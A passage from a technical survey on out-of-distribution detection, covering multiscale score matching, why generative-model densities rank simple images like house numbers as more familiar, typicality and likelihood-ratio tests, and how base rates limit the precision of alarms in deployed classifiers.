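Adding noise to the data spreads the clusters until they overlap, so some data fall where the gradient depends on the clusters' weights. Take two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −6 and +6. If one mixture weights the curves equally and another gives the right-hand curve 80%, the log-density gradients of the two mixtures differ by 3.6 at the midpoint. But the equal mixture is about 30 million times less dense there than at either centre, so training examples will almost never fall near the midpoint. After adding noise with a standard deviation of 6, the gradients at the midpoint differ by only 0.10, but the midpoint is now the densest point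 of the equal mixture.

Noise also extends training into the space around the data. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ moves an image a distance of about 0.55. Two images whose pixels typically differ by 0.3 are about 17 apart, so noise has to be about thirty times stronger to cover that distance. Even then, it moves images in random directions, few of which lead to another kind of photograph.

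Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, measure how strongly a loss averaged over noise levels responds to an error in the mixture weights. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, train with a loss of this kind. The squared error in the weight is at most the loss divided by this sensitivity. For mixtures of Gaussians in any number of dimensions, they prove a lower bound on the sensitivity, so a small loss implies accurate weights. A poor choice of noise levels can lower the sensitivity. The theory is still limited to simple cases. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind does not cover estimating the centres and weights of the clusters together.

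These results concern the images that a diffusion model generates, which depend on the gradients at all noise levels. A detector that uses the density of a clean image depends on the lowest levels, where the clusters are separate. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) argues that averaging over noise levels may therefore not solve the problem. The cluster weights can be right at high noise and wrong at lower noise, and also matching second derivatives does not fix this.

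At a low noise level $\sigma$, the gradient seems to be more informative about where the data lie than about how common each kind of example is. *When Scores Learn Geometry* assumes that the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface and finds that information about the surface is stronger than information about the density on it by a factor that grows as $1/\sigma^2$. Information about the surface may be enough for a detector, which could measure how far an input is from the surface without ranking the points on it by density.

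### A detector built from gradients at ten noise levels

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector from these gradients. It uses a separate denoising network without class labels, so it is not a way of reading a classifier's logits. It works as follows:

1. Train the network to estimate log-density gradients at ten noise levels, from $\sigma=0.01$ to $\sigma=1$.
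2. For each training image, compute the length of the gradient at every level, which gives ten numbers.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a mixture of Gaussians or a nearest-neighbour search, to these lists of ten numbers.
4. Flag a new image if its ten numbers are unusual under that model.

Several noise levels are needed because some outliers lie on a small, isolated peak of the density. The gradient at the top of any peak is zero, so its length at a single noise level can be the same for a rare input and a common one. In a one-dimensional example, Mahmood and colleagues placed the familiar data around 10 and a small cluster of outliers around 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 was too weak to connect the two groups, and the outliers' gradients stayed small. With a standard deviation of 20, the gradients grew because the familiar data now influenced the density at 50. But this much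 noise made outliers closer to the familiar data hard to distinguish from it. On CIFAR-10, detection was worse with only the largest noise level or only three levels than with ten.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.991, depending on the model in step 3, and its best FPR95 was 4.1%. JEM's log density had an AUROC of 0.67 in the same comparison. The detector's AUROC was also nearly 1.00 against Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images. But these images were resized, and the artifacts in the resized LSUN images would be especially likely to help a detector very sensitive to fine pixel noise. The main tests also omit CIFAR-100, the near OOD set on which many other methods perform poorly.

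Mahmood and colleagues trained the detector on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested it on scans of younger children. For comparison, they trained a classifier to distinguish the older children's scans from those of one-year-olds and used its largest softmax probability as the detection score.

| Age of unfamiliar group | AUROC, ten gradient lengths | FPR95, ten gradient lengths | AUROC, largest softmax |
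|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.999 | 0.2% | 1.000 |
| 2 years | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.648 |
| 4 years | 0.961 | 23.7% | 0.800 |
| 6 years | 0.950 | 30.5% | 0.815 |

The classifier was excellent on the age group it had trained on and much worse on the others. The detector had seen no younger children. The scans of older and younger children came from different research projects, so differences between scanners may have made detection easier. But detection became harder as the children's ages approached those in the training data, so scanner differences can't be the whole explanation if all the younger groups were scanned in the same way.

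*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) extends the method to patches of an image, so it can locate anomalies. In both versions, the final decision depends on whether the gradient lengths are typical of the training data. Gradient lengths can be typical or atypical at any density, so good detection here doesn't support the third premise, that unfamiliar inputs have low density.

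### Classifiers that also remove noise

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, combined cross-entropy with denoising score matching in a single network. They split the joint log density into the log posterior, which comes from ordinary logits, and a separate term for the density of the image:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y|x)-\tfrac12\big(w\cdot h(x)\big)^2-\log Z$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $w$ is a learned weight vector. The squared term replaces the energy score, so the degree of freedom that cross-entropy does not constrain has its own output and training loss. Both parts use noisy images, but with different ranges of noise.

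A standard ResNet-18 has poor gradients for denoising, so Thiry and Guth used smooth units, removed the constants that each layer adds, and replaced batch normalisation, which behaves differently in training and in use. On CIFAR-10 the joint network was 96.3% accurate, compared with 96.1% for the same network trained only to classify and 96.5% for a standard ResNet-18. Training took 1.3 hours, compared with 36 for the less accurate JEM on older hardware. Thiry and Guth consider ImageNet out of reach for JEM's method. Their joint network was 68.6% accurate on it, compared with 69.8% for a standard ResNet-18, and took about twice as long to train.

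A classifier can therefore learn about the density of images with little loss of accuracy. The quality of that density is less clear. Images sampled from the network were worse than those from standard diffusion models. The training images were also altered differently for the two losses, with blends of several photographs used only for classification. Thiry and Guth acknowledge that this difference contradicts the assumption of a single joint density. They name OOD detection as a possible application but report no test of it.

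### Normalised densities from dual score matching

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, address the relative weight of clusters directly. Their network takes a noisy image $\tilde x$ and the noise variance $t$ and outputs an energy $U(\tilde x,t)$, the negative log density at that noise level. Training fits two derivatives of this energy. The derivative with respect to the image uses the denoising objective. The derivative with respect to $t$ has its own target, which for an image with $d$ pixel values is

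$$\frac{d}{2t}-\frac{\|\tilde x-x\|^2}{2t^2}$$

The second derivative links the noise levels. To compare two separate clusters, one can follow the energy from the first cluster up to a noise level where the clusters merge, move across, and come back down to the second. This whole path passes through regions with training data, whereas the direct path at zero noise crosses a gap with none. The largest noise level also supplies the normalising constant, because the density there is almost exactly a Gaussian whose constant is known.

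Guth and colleagues tested dual score matching on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with the same centre but different widths. It recovered the relative densities, which ordinary score matching got wrong. This doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, and *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* argues that matching the derivative with respect to noise can also miss errors in the mixture weights.

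On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the network's average log density on new images was comparable to that of the best existing models. Training took 120 hours on one GPU, compared with 32 hours for an ordinary denoising network. But the trained network computed the density of 50,000 images in 12 seconds instead of more than three hours, a speedup that matters for monitoring distribution shift.

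Guth and colleagues also trained two networks on separate halves of the data and compared their densities. When each was trained on 100,000 images, the two gave nearly the same values relative to the range of densities within the test set, which spanned a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. They still differed by about 0.1 decibels per pixel, or a factor of about $10^{41}$ in density. That difference is small enough that the densities can rank a plain image against a busy one, but far too large to recover how common different kinds of image are.

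None of this tests detection, and Guth and colleagues warn that "out-of-distribution detection may be unreliable" with their model. The training objective does not control the energy away from the data, which they consider a limitation of all current score-based and unnormalised energy-based models. Training across noise levels connects the clusters in the training data, but a cluster of unfamiliar photographs stays outside the noisy training data until the noise is strong enough to hide what the photographs show.

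Their measurements weaken the case for reading JEM's tendency to assign high density to objects on white backgrounds as a sign that it failed to learn the density. Under this much better model, the photographs with the highest density also showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest density were full of fine texture. Reducing an image's contrast raised its density, and a uniform grey image had a higher density than any of the example photographs. Fog also reduces contrast, so a density alarm might treat a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

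## When density fails as a test for unfamiliar data

The third premise holds that unfamiliar inputs fall where the density is low. It would be in doubt if adding fog to an image of a road raised the density the model assigned to it. Researchers have studied this kind of failure mostly in generative models, which are trained only to model the density of images. A classifier that is also trained to model density, like JEM, could fail for the same reasons. Some of the proposed explanations would apply even to a model that had learned the density exactly, so if they are right, better training wouldn't help.

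### House numbers denser than the training photographs

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10. Glow converts an image, through a series of invertible steps, into a point with the same number of dimensions. It computes the image's density by multiplying the Gaussian density at that point by a factor for how much the steps stretch the space around the image.

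They reported density in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Images | Bits per dimension, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 3.46 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.59 |

The gap of 1.07 bits between the first two rows applies to each of 3,072 pixel values, so the density at a typical house-number image was about $10^{994}$ times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. In the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, Glow's density had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers. Flagging high densities instead of low ones would raise that to 0.95, but it would also lower the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.57 to 0.43 on faces, both worse than chance.

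Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two kinds of generative model besides Glow, and in models trained on clothing, faces and ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers received higher density throughout training. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

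### Variance, complexity and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the spread of pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but those of house numbers vary less. If the model's log density curves downwards around the shared average, images that stay closer to the average get a higher density. For a data set $q$ with the same mean as the training data, the difference in average log density is approximately

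$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big[H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{\text{data}})\big]$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the log density at the mean and the two $\Sigma$ matrices describe the spread of each data set. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, they calculated that this difference favours house numbers whatever weights the model has learned. They also tested the idea by moving the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which raised the density of both data sets. The formula is a rough guide, because it extrapolates from one central image to photographs far away from it.

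Variance is one aspect of an image's complexity. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density across many data sets was stronger than −0.9. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until each image was a single colour, the density rose. Compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the generative model did.

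Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more general explanation. If unfamiliar inputs come from a distribution $Q$, their average log density under a model $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)-H(Q)$$

The first term penalises $Q$ for differing from the model. The second is the entropy of $Q$, which measures how spread out $Q$ is and does not depend on the model. A concentrated distribution can therefore have a high average density even if it differs a lot from the training data.

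A density test can fail badly even when the density is exact. Suppose that familiar inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that unfamiliar inputs are the same except that the standard deviation is 0.5. The unfamiliar inputs' divergence from the familiar distribution lowers their average log-density by 318 nats (units of the natural logarithm), but their lower entropy raises it by 693. Their log-density is therefore 375 nats higher on average than that of familiar inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to get from such averages to individual inputs. Here it implies that the unfamiliar input has the higher density in at least 99.6% of random pairs, so the test's AUROC is below 0.004.

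### Flow architecture and estimation error

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines the flows' internal computations. Each step of a flow like Glow leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to compute a shift and a scale for the rest. A larger scale increases one part of the density but magnifies whatever the shift has failed to cancel, which lowers the other, Gaussian part. A large scale therefore raises the overall density only where the flow accurately predicts the pixels it changes.

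Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict pixels well without representing what the image shows. A flow trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. Kirichenko and colleagues then made it harder to copy from neighbours by having each step predict the top half of an image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The flow compensated by encoding information about one half in the other and recovering it in the next step.

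Restricting the network that computes the shift and scale worked better. With a narrow enough layer in the middle of that network, the clothing model gave digits a lower density than clothing. A similar change to a model trained on faces helped only partly, as the model still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Flows do have the capacity to separate two data sets, since they did so easily when training explicitly lowered the density of one.

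This is good evidence about how flows fail, but the other generative models also fail, and they don't use the same steps. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a reason that applies more widely. They prove that for any bounded density, another density exists that is identical at every training image and as high as desired at any finite set of other images. Both have the same training likelihood, so the design of the network must determine which one training finds.

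Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that no detector can work against every unfamiliar distribution, and argue that the basic problem is estimation error. The true density of house-number images under the CIFAR-10 distribution should be zero, because nobody would expect to draw one from it, however many images they drew.

A very small error can lead a model to assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a model wrongly assigns one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a slightly higher probability than each familiar one. Yet the average loss on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, and just one generated image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Good samples and a good test likelihood therefore don't rule out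 this failure.

Something similar seems to have happened with house numbers, judging by the figures Nalisnick and colleagues reported. A Glow model trained on house numbers averaged 2.06 bits per dimension on them, compared with 2.39 for the model trained on CIFAR-10. The difference is about 1,000 bits per image, so a typical house-number image was about $2^{1000}$ times less dense under the CIFAR-10 model than under the house-number model. The CIFAR-10 model probably assigned negligible total probability to the region of house numbers, even though each image there had a higher density than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

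Most of these explanations are compatible. Low complexity identifies the images that get too much density, the entropy formula explains why concentrated data sets benefit, and the design of a flow explains how the model comes to assign them such high density. The disagreement is over whether an exact density would fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues think it would not, although they admit that their assumption about house numbers is untestable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly agree. If the two kinds of image don't overlap at all, the KL term is infinite under an exact density. Real models give finite values, so poor fit is probably part of the problem.

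### An exact density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density-based detection even when the density is exact. Their argument is that a density depends on how the inputs are written down. If an invertible function $f$ converts an input $x$ to new coordinates $z$, then for a single number

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

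The density falls where $f$ spreads values out and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose a single pixel's stored value $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $0.5+x$. Image files commonly store something close to the square root of the light intensity, so squaring the stored value roughly recovers the intensity.

| Stored value | Light intensity | Density of the stored value | Density of the intensity |
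|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 0.78 |

The darker pixel has the lower density in one system and the higher density in the other, though both densities are exact and describe the same pixels. The effect compounds across an image. For a CIFAR-sized image, the conversion raises the log-density of an image with every value at 0.2 by about 4,600 nats relative to one with every value at 0.9. This is twice the log-density gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow.

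Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates. They prove that density can't meet this standard. For essentially any ranking of the inputs, a change of coordinates can make the exact density follow that ranking, and it only needs to alter one coordinate of each input. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

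They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours, in which white pixels are rare and almost all the others are black, so white looks anomalous. But the shades of black cover a thousand times the volume that white does, so the two densities are equal, and a density detector would flag only one particular dark grey.

Engineers have to choose between stored values and light intensity, and they don't make that choice with anomaly detection in mind. Le Lan and Dinh similarly point out that camera settings and image processing transform the input before any model receives it. The objection that engineers don't choose coordinates to confuse a detector applies only to the more contrived examples.

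Another reply is that pixel values are whole numbers, so a complete image file has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling files doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly to this case. But someone still has to choose how finely to divide colours into levels, and that choice determines how many distinct files count as the same plain grey image.

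Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so changing coordinates could never give a house number outside the CIFAR-10 distribution a higher density than a photograph inside it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive, so the two distributions overlap.

This answer is correct but weak. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a house number's nearest CIFAR-10 image is 5 units away, or about 0.09 per pixel value. The house number's log density would then be more than 100,000 nats below that of a typical noisy photograph, so a shift of a few thousand nats would not change their order. An exact density would probably work for images this different. The coordinate argument is much stronger for unusual members of familiar classes,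 such as a dog in fog, which lie within the data distribution.

### Typical sets

Even in fixed coordinates, the inputs with the highest density can be extremely rare. For example, a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate has log density $-r^2/2$ plus a constant at distance $r$ from its centre, so its density is highest at the centre. But $r^2$ is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. For almost every sample, this sum is close to 1,000, so $r$ is close to $\sqrt{1000}$, or 31.6.

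| Distance from the centre | Log density relative to a usual sample | Log chance of a sample near this distance, relative to 31.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +500 | minus infinity |
| 20 | +300 | −158 |
| 31.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −300 | −65 |

The log density of a 1000-dimensional standard Gaussian is about 500 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample, but there is almost no volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{999}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 31.6. The shell around that radius is an example of a typical set, the region where the log density is close to its average and where nearly all samples fall.

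A detector that flags the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest density would flag only points more than about 32.8 from the centre. It would accept points at or near the centre, even though familiar inputs essentially never fall there. The inputs with standard deviation 0.5 lie about 15.8 from the centre, so it would accept them too.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether inputs lie in the typical set. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

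$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

and flags the batch if the result is too large. Here $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The threshold comes from repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from familiar data held back from training. Densities that are too high now raise an alarm as well as those that are too low.

They tested it on the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and these are the shares of batches flagged:

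| Batch size | New CIFAR-10 images | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 42% | 64% |
| 10 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging over ten images makes the test powerful but requires all ten to come from the same source. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for most applications. It is reasonable when a change affects every input, as a new camera does, but much less so when the test must detect a single strange object.

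The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar densities. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. For a Glow model trained on faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 images were so close to those of new faces that no threshold could reliably separate them.

Zhang and colleagues construct an example of this failure. They move each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. Its density under the Gaussian is unchanged, so neither a density test nor a typicality test can do better than guessing, although the line would be obvious in a plot.

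Zhang and colleagues also question the principle behind typicality tests. Suppose each bit of a long string is 1 with probability 75%. The single most probable string is all ones, but it isn't typical, because typical strings have about 75% ones. If we replace one string in the set of typical strings with the string of all ones, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. So the fact that the typical set is small and contains nearly all the probability doesn't explain why the string of all ones should count as an anomaly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests succeed because they correct for models that give some images too high a density.

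*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) disputes this view. Its test applies a transformation that should turn familiar inputs into pure noise, then looks for any remaining structure. The test worked well with existing generative models, so the paper concludes that the earlier failures are not clear evidence of badly fitted models. However, a test can work on an imperfect model, so this result is compatible with both views. In practice, whether the models are badly fitted matters less than whether unusually high scores should trigger an alarm, and for Glow they clearly should.

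### Comparing two densities

A more principled remedy is to compare the density of an input with its density under a second, "background" distribution $b$:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

An image that has high density merely because it is simple should have high density under both distributions, so the effect cancels in the ratio. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the unfamiliar inputs cancels on average. Le Lan and Dinh note that the ratio is the same in any coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. In the pixel example, a background that made all stored values equally likely would give the same ratios, 0.70 and 1.40, before and after squaring.

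By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio is also the best possible score if $b$ is the actual distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Density alone is not guaranteed to be the best score when the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating one trained Glow model as the true source of familiar images, so they knew the exact density. That density separated these images from faces with an AUROC of 0.96. The density from a second, less accurate model trained on samples from the first reached 0.98.

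Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method rather than a mere fix. But the background distribution is hard to choose. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, the ratio detects the concentrated inputs almost perfectly when the background has a standard deviation of 0.5. When the standard deviation is 2, the ratio still rises towards the centre, so it ranks the inputs in completely the wrong order. A poor guess about the unfamiliar inputs can thus make the ratio as bad as the density alone.

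Ren and colleagues (2019) trained the background model on randomly altered copies of the familiar data. The alterations are meant to destroy the content while keeping general features, such as the black background of a handwritten digit. Serrà and colleagues object that this requires training a second model and choosing two settings, and that both models must capture the background equally well.

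One method uses an image compressor as the background model. A compressed file of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so more probable images have shorter files. The score is the number of bits that the generative model saves compared with the compressor. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph compresses to 5 bits per dimension and a house number to 3. With Glow's average densities, the model saves 1.54 bits per dimension on the photograph and 0.61 on the house number, so the score correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar.

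Serrà and colleagues tested this correction on Glow and PixelCNN++, a model that predicts pixels one after another. Both were trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs.

| Images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| CelebA faces | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
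| Tiny ImageNet | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The correction fixed the failure on house numbers but helped much less with photographs of similar complexity. Some of the remaining success is also misleading. The familiar group consisted of training images, and the corrected Glow score could partly distinguish even new CIFAR-10 images from those, with an AUROC of 0.62 (last row). Its AUROC of 0.74 on CIFAR-100 should therefore be compared with 0.62 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance. PixelCNN++ did not have this problem, and its corrected score was barely better than chance on CIFAR-100.

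### Gradient norms and diffusion models

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed a different remedy for JEM. Their score is minus the length of the log-density gradient:

$$-\left\|\nabla_x\log p(x)\right\|$$

They reasoned that if an input outside the typical set has high density, it must lie on a narrow peak, where the density changes quickly, so the gradient there should be large.

| Unfamiliar images | JEM, log density | JEM, gradient length | JEM, largest softmax |
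|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CelebA | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The score had clearly higher AUROCs than the density, but the largest softmax probability of the same network was at least as good on everything except the blends. The score was also not reliable with Glow, where its AUROC was 0.95 on house numbers but 0.29 on faces and 0.27 on the blends.

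The reasoning behind the score fails even for the Gaussian. The length of its log-density gradient is $r$, the distance from the centre, so it is zero at the centre and about 31.6 for a typical sample. The score is therefore highest at the centre and ranks all inputs exactly as the density does. JEM's improvement must come from something particular to the shape of its density, so it is not good evidence that short gradients identify typical inputs.

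Learning the density by removing noise, as a diffusion model does, is unlikely to solve the problem, since the model of Guth and colleagues still assigned higher density to images with little detail. The gradients at several noise levels seem more useful. The detector of Mahmood and colleagues is in effect a typicality test that uses ten measurements instead of one. An unfamiliar image is less likely to match familiar ones on all ten than on just one, and the detector can test a single image at a time.

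### Which failures apply to a classifier

These failures apply most directly to classifiers trained as density models. JEM, like Glow, is trained to assign high density to the training images, and it also gave higher densities to images with plain backgrounds. It did better than Glow on house numbers, although Knopov found that result unstable. Even if better training brought such a model closer to the density of the pixels, the entropy formula gives no reason to expect simple images to stop scoring highly.

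Cross-entropy does not train an ordinary classifier to predict pixels, so the KL term can be enormous even for the training data. The entropy formula still holds for the classifier's implicit density, but entropy no longer determines which data set scores higher. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier's energy score detected house numbers fairly well, where Glow failed almost completely. Glow did better on noise, giving it a much lower density than photographs, while the ordinary classifier studied by Srinivas and Fleuret gave noisy images a higher density than clean ones. A generative model's failure on house numbers or success on noise is therefore not evidence of how well the energy score works.

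Changing coordinates doesn't affect the energy score. If an engineer stores images as light intensities and converts them back before classification, every image keeps the same logits and the same rank. But storing them this way can change how the images rank by data density. The energy score could therefore match the data density in one coordinate system and not in the other. This is a problem for interpreting the score as a density, but not for using it as a detector.

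One part of the lesson about typical sets carries over, which is that unfamiliar data can score too high as well as too low. The usual energy detector flags only low scores, so it accepts any input that produces unusually large logits. It would accept all the unscaled images that Elflein and colleagues tested, which scored above essentially every CIFAR-10 image. A second threshold for scores that are too high would catch them, but would also cause some extra false alarms. This threshold would not depend on the implicit density being right, because it can be set from the scores of familiar data. Nalisnick and colleagues set $\hat H$ and their threshold this way, and in their experiments it worked markedly better than using samples from the model.

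Fitting a density to a classifier's features avoids much of the bias towards simple images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the familiar data had the higher average density in every pair of datasets they tested. The AUROC was close to 1 for models trained on faces or house numbers, but only 0.73 for the model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers. Features are another choice of coordinates, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies, but distances between features are more likely to reflect what the images show.

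Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that energy fine-tuning with outlier images ranks inputs by a ratio of densities, so its ideal score doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates or on how simple an image is. Its weakness is that it depends on which outliers are chosen. The third premise fails for pixel densities as models currently learn them, and the available fixes replace it with an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

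## From a score to an alarm in a running system

The fourth premise is that flagging unfamiliar inputs makes a system safer. A good AUROC or FPR95 doesn't establish this. Neither measure reflects how rarely unfamiliar inputs arrive, or whether the classifier would have mislabelled the flagged inputs.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs a day and 1% of them are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, but it also accepts 33% of OOD inputs, which is the energy score's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 experiment. The monitor then catches 67 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 67 of the 562 alarms, or 12%, are correct.

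Bayes' rule separates the two causes of this result. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, then

$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{share of OOD inputs flagged}}{\text{share of familiar inputs flagged}}$$

In the example this is 1/99 × 13.4, or about one correct alarm for every seven false ones. The detector determines only the second factor. The first, the base rate, depends on where the system operates and has a large effect on the result.

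| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 67 of 100 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 670 of 1,000 | 450 | 60% |
| 50% | 3,350 of 5,000 | 250 | 93% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images resembles the last row. Most working systems are probably closer to the first two.

The effect of moving the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that familiar and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width. The figures in the example then imply that the centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of 0.93. With 1% of inputs OOD, other thresholds would give these results:

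| Familiar inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 67 | 495 | 12% |
| 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 10 | 61% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm more credible, but only by letting most of the OOD inputs through.

An alarm that is right 12% of the time can still help a human reviewer find OOD inputs. A random sample of 562 inputs would contain only five or six, so searching the flagged inputs instead is about twelve times more productive. The same alarm would be a bad trigger for emergency braking, because the car would brake unnecessarily 495 times a day.

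*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) provides a similar example. It tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path agrees with its stated reasoning, using 9 unsafe plans and 91 safe ones. The versions that describe positions relative to the car flagged five or six of the unsafe plans and raised 28 to 44 false alarms, so at most 18% of their alarms were correct. Versions that also used lane information caught more unsafe plans and raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Even if one had caught all nine unsafe plans with only 18 false alarms, two thirds of its alarms would have been false.

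Speed matters too. The driving model in that test makes ten plans a second, and some of the monitors rely on a language model that can barely keep up. The energy score has an advantage here because it adds almost no delay.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An alarm could mean that an input is unfamiliar, that the classifier's answer is probably wrong, or that the whole stream of inputs has changed. A detector can be good at detecting one of these and poor at detecting the others.

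*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor for individual inputs should predict the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that the model labels correctly. This scope depends on the model, whereas the usual definition of an OOD input depends only on the training data.

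In one example, a ResNet-34 correctly labelled 94% of a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, then 80%, 55% and 38% as their brightness was increased. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become OOD. A detector that flagged all of them at the first increase in brightness would reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

To test how well OOD detection can substitute for error prediction, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three with adversarial images. They used two networks, for a total of 54 combinations.

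When the OOD images come from new classes, the classifier mislabels all of them, because it has no correct label to give. Even so, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of these tests. These errors were all on familiar images. With altered and adversarial images, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images the classifier had labelled correctly.

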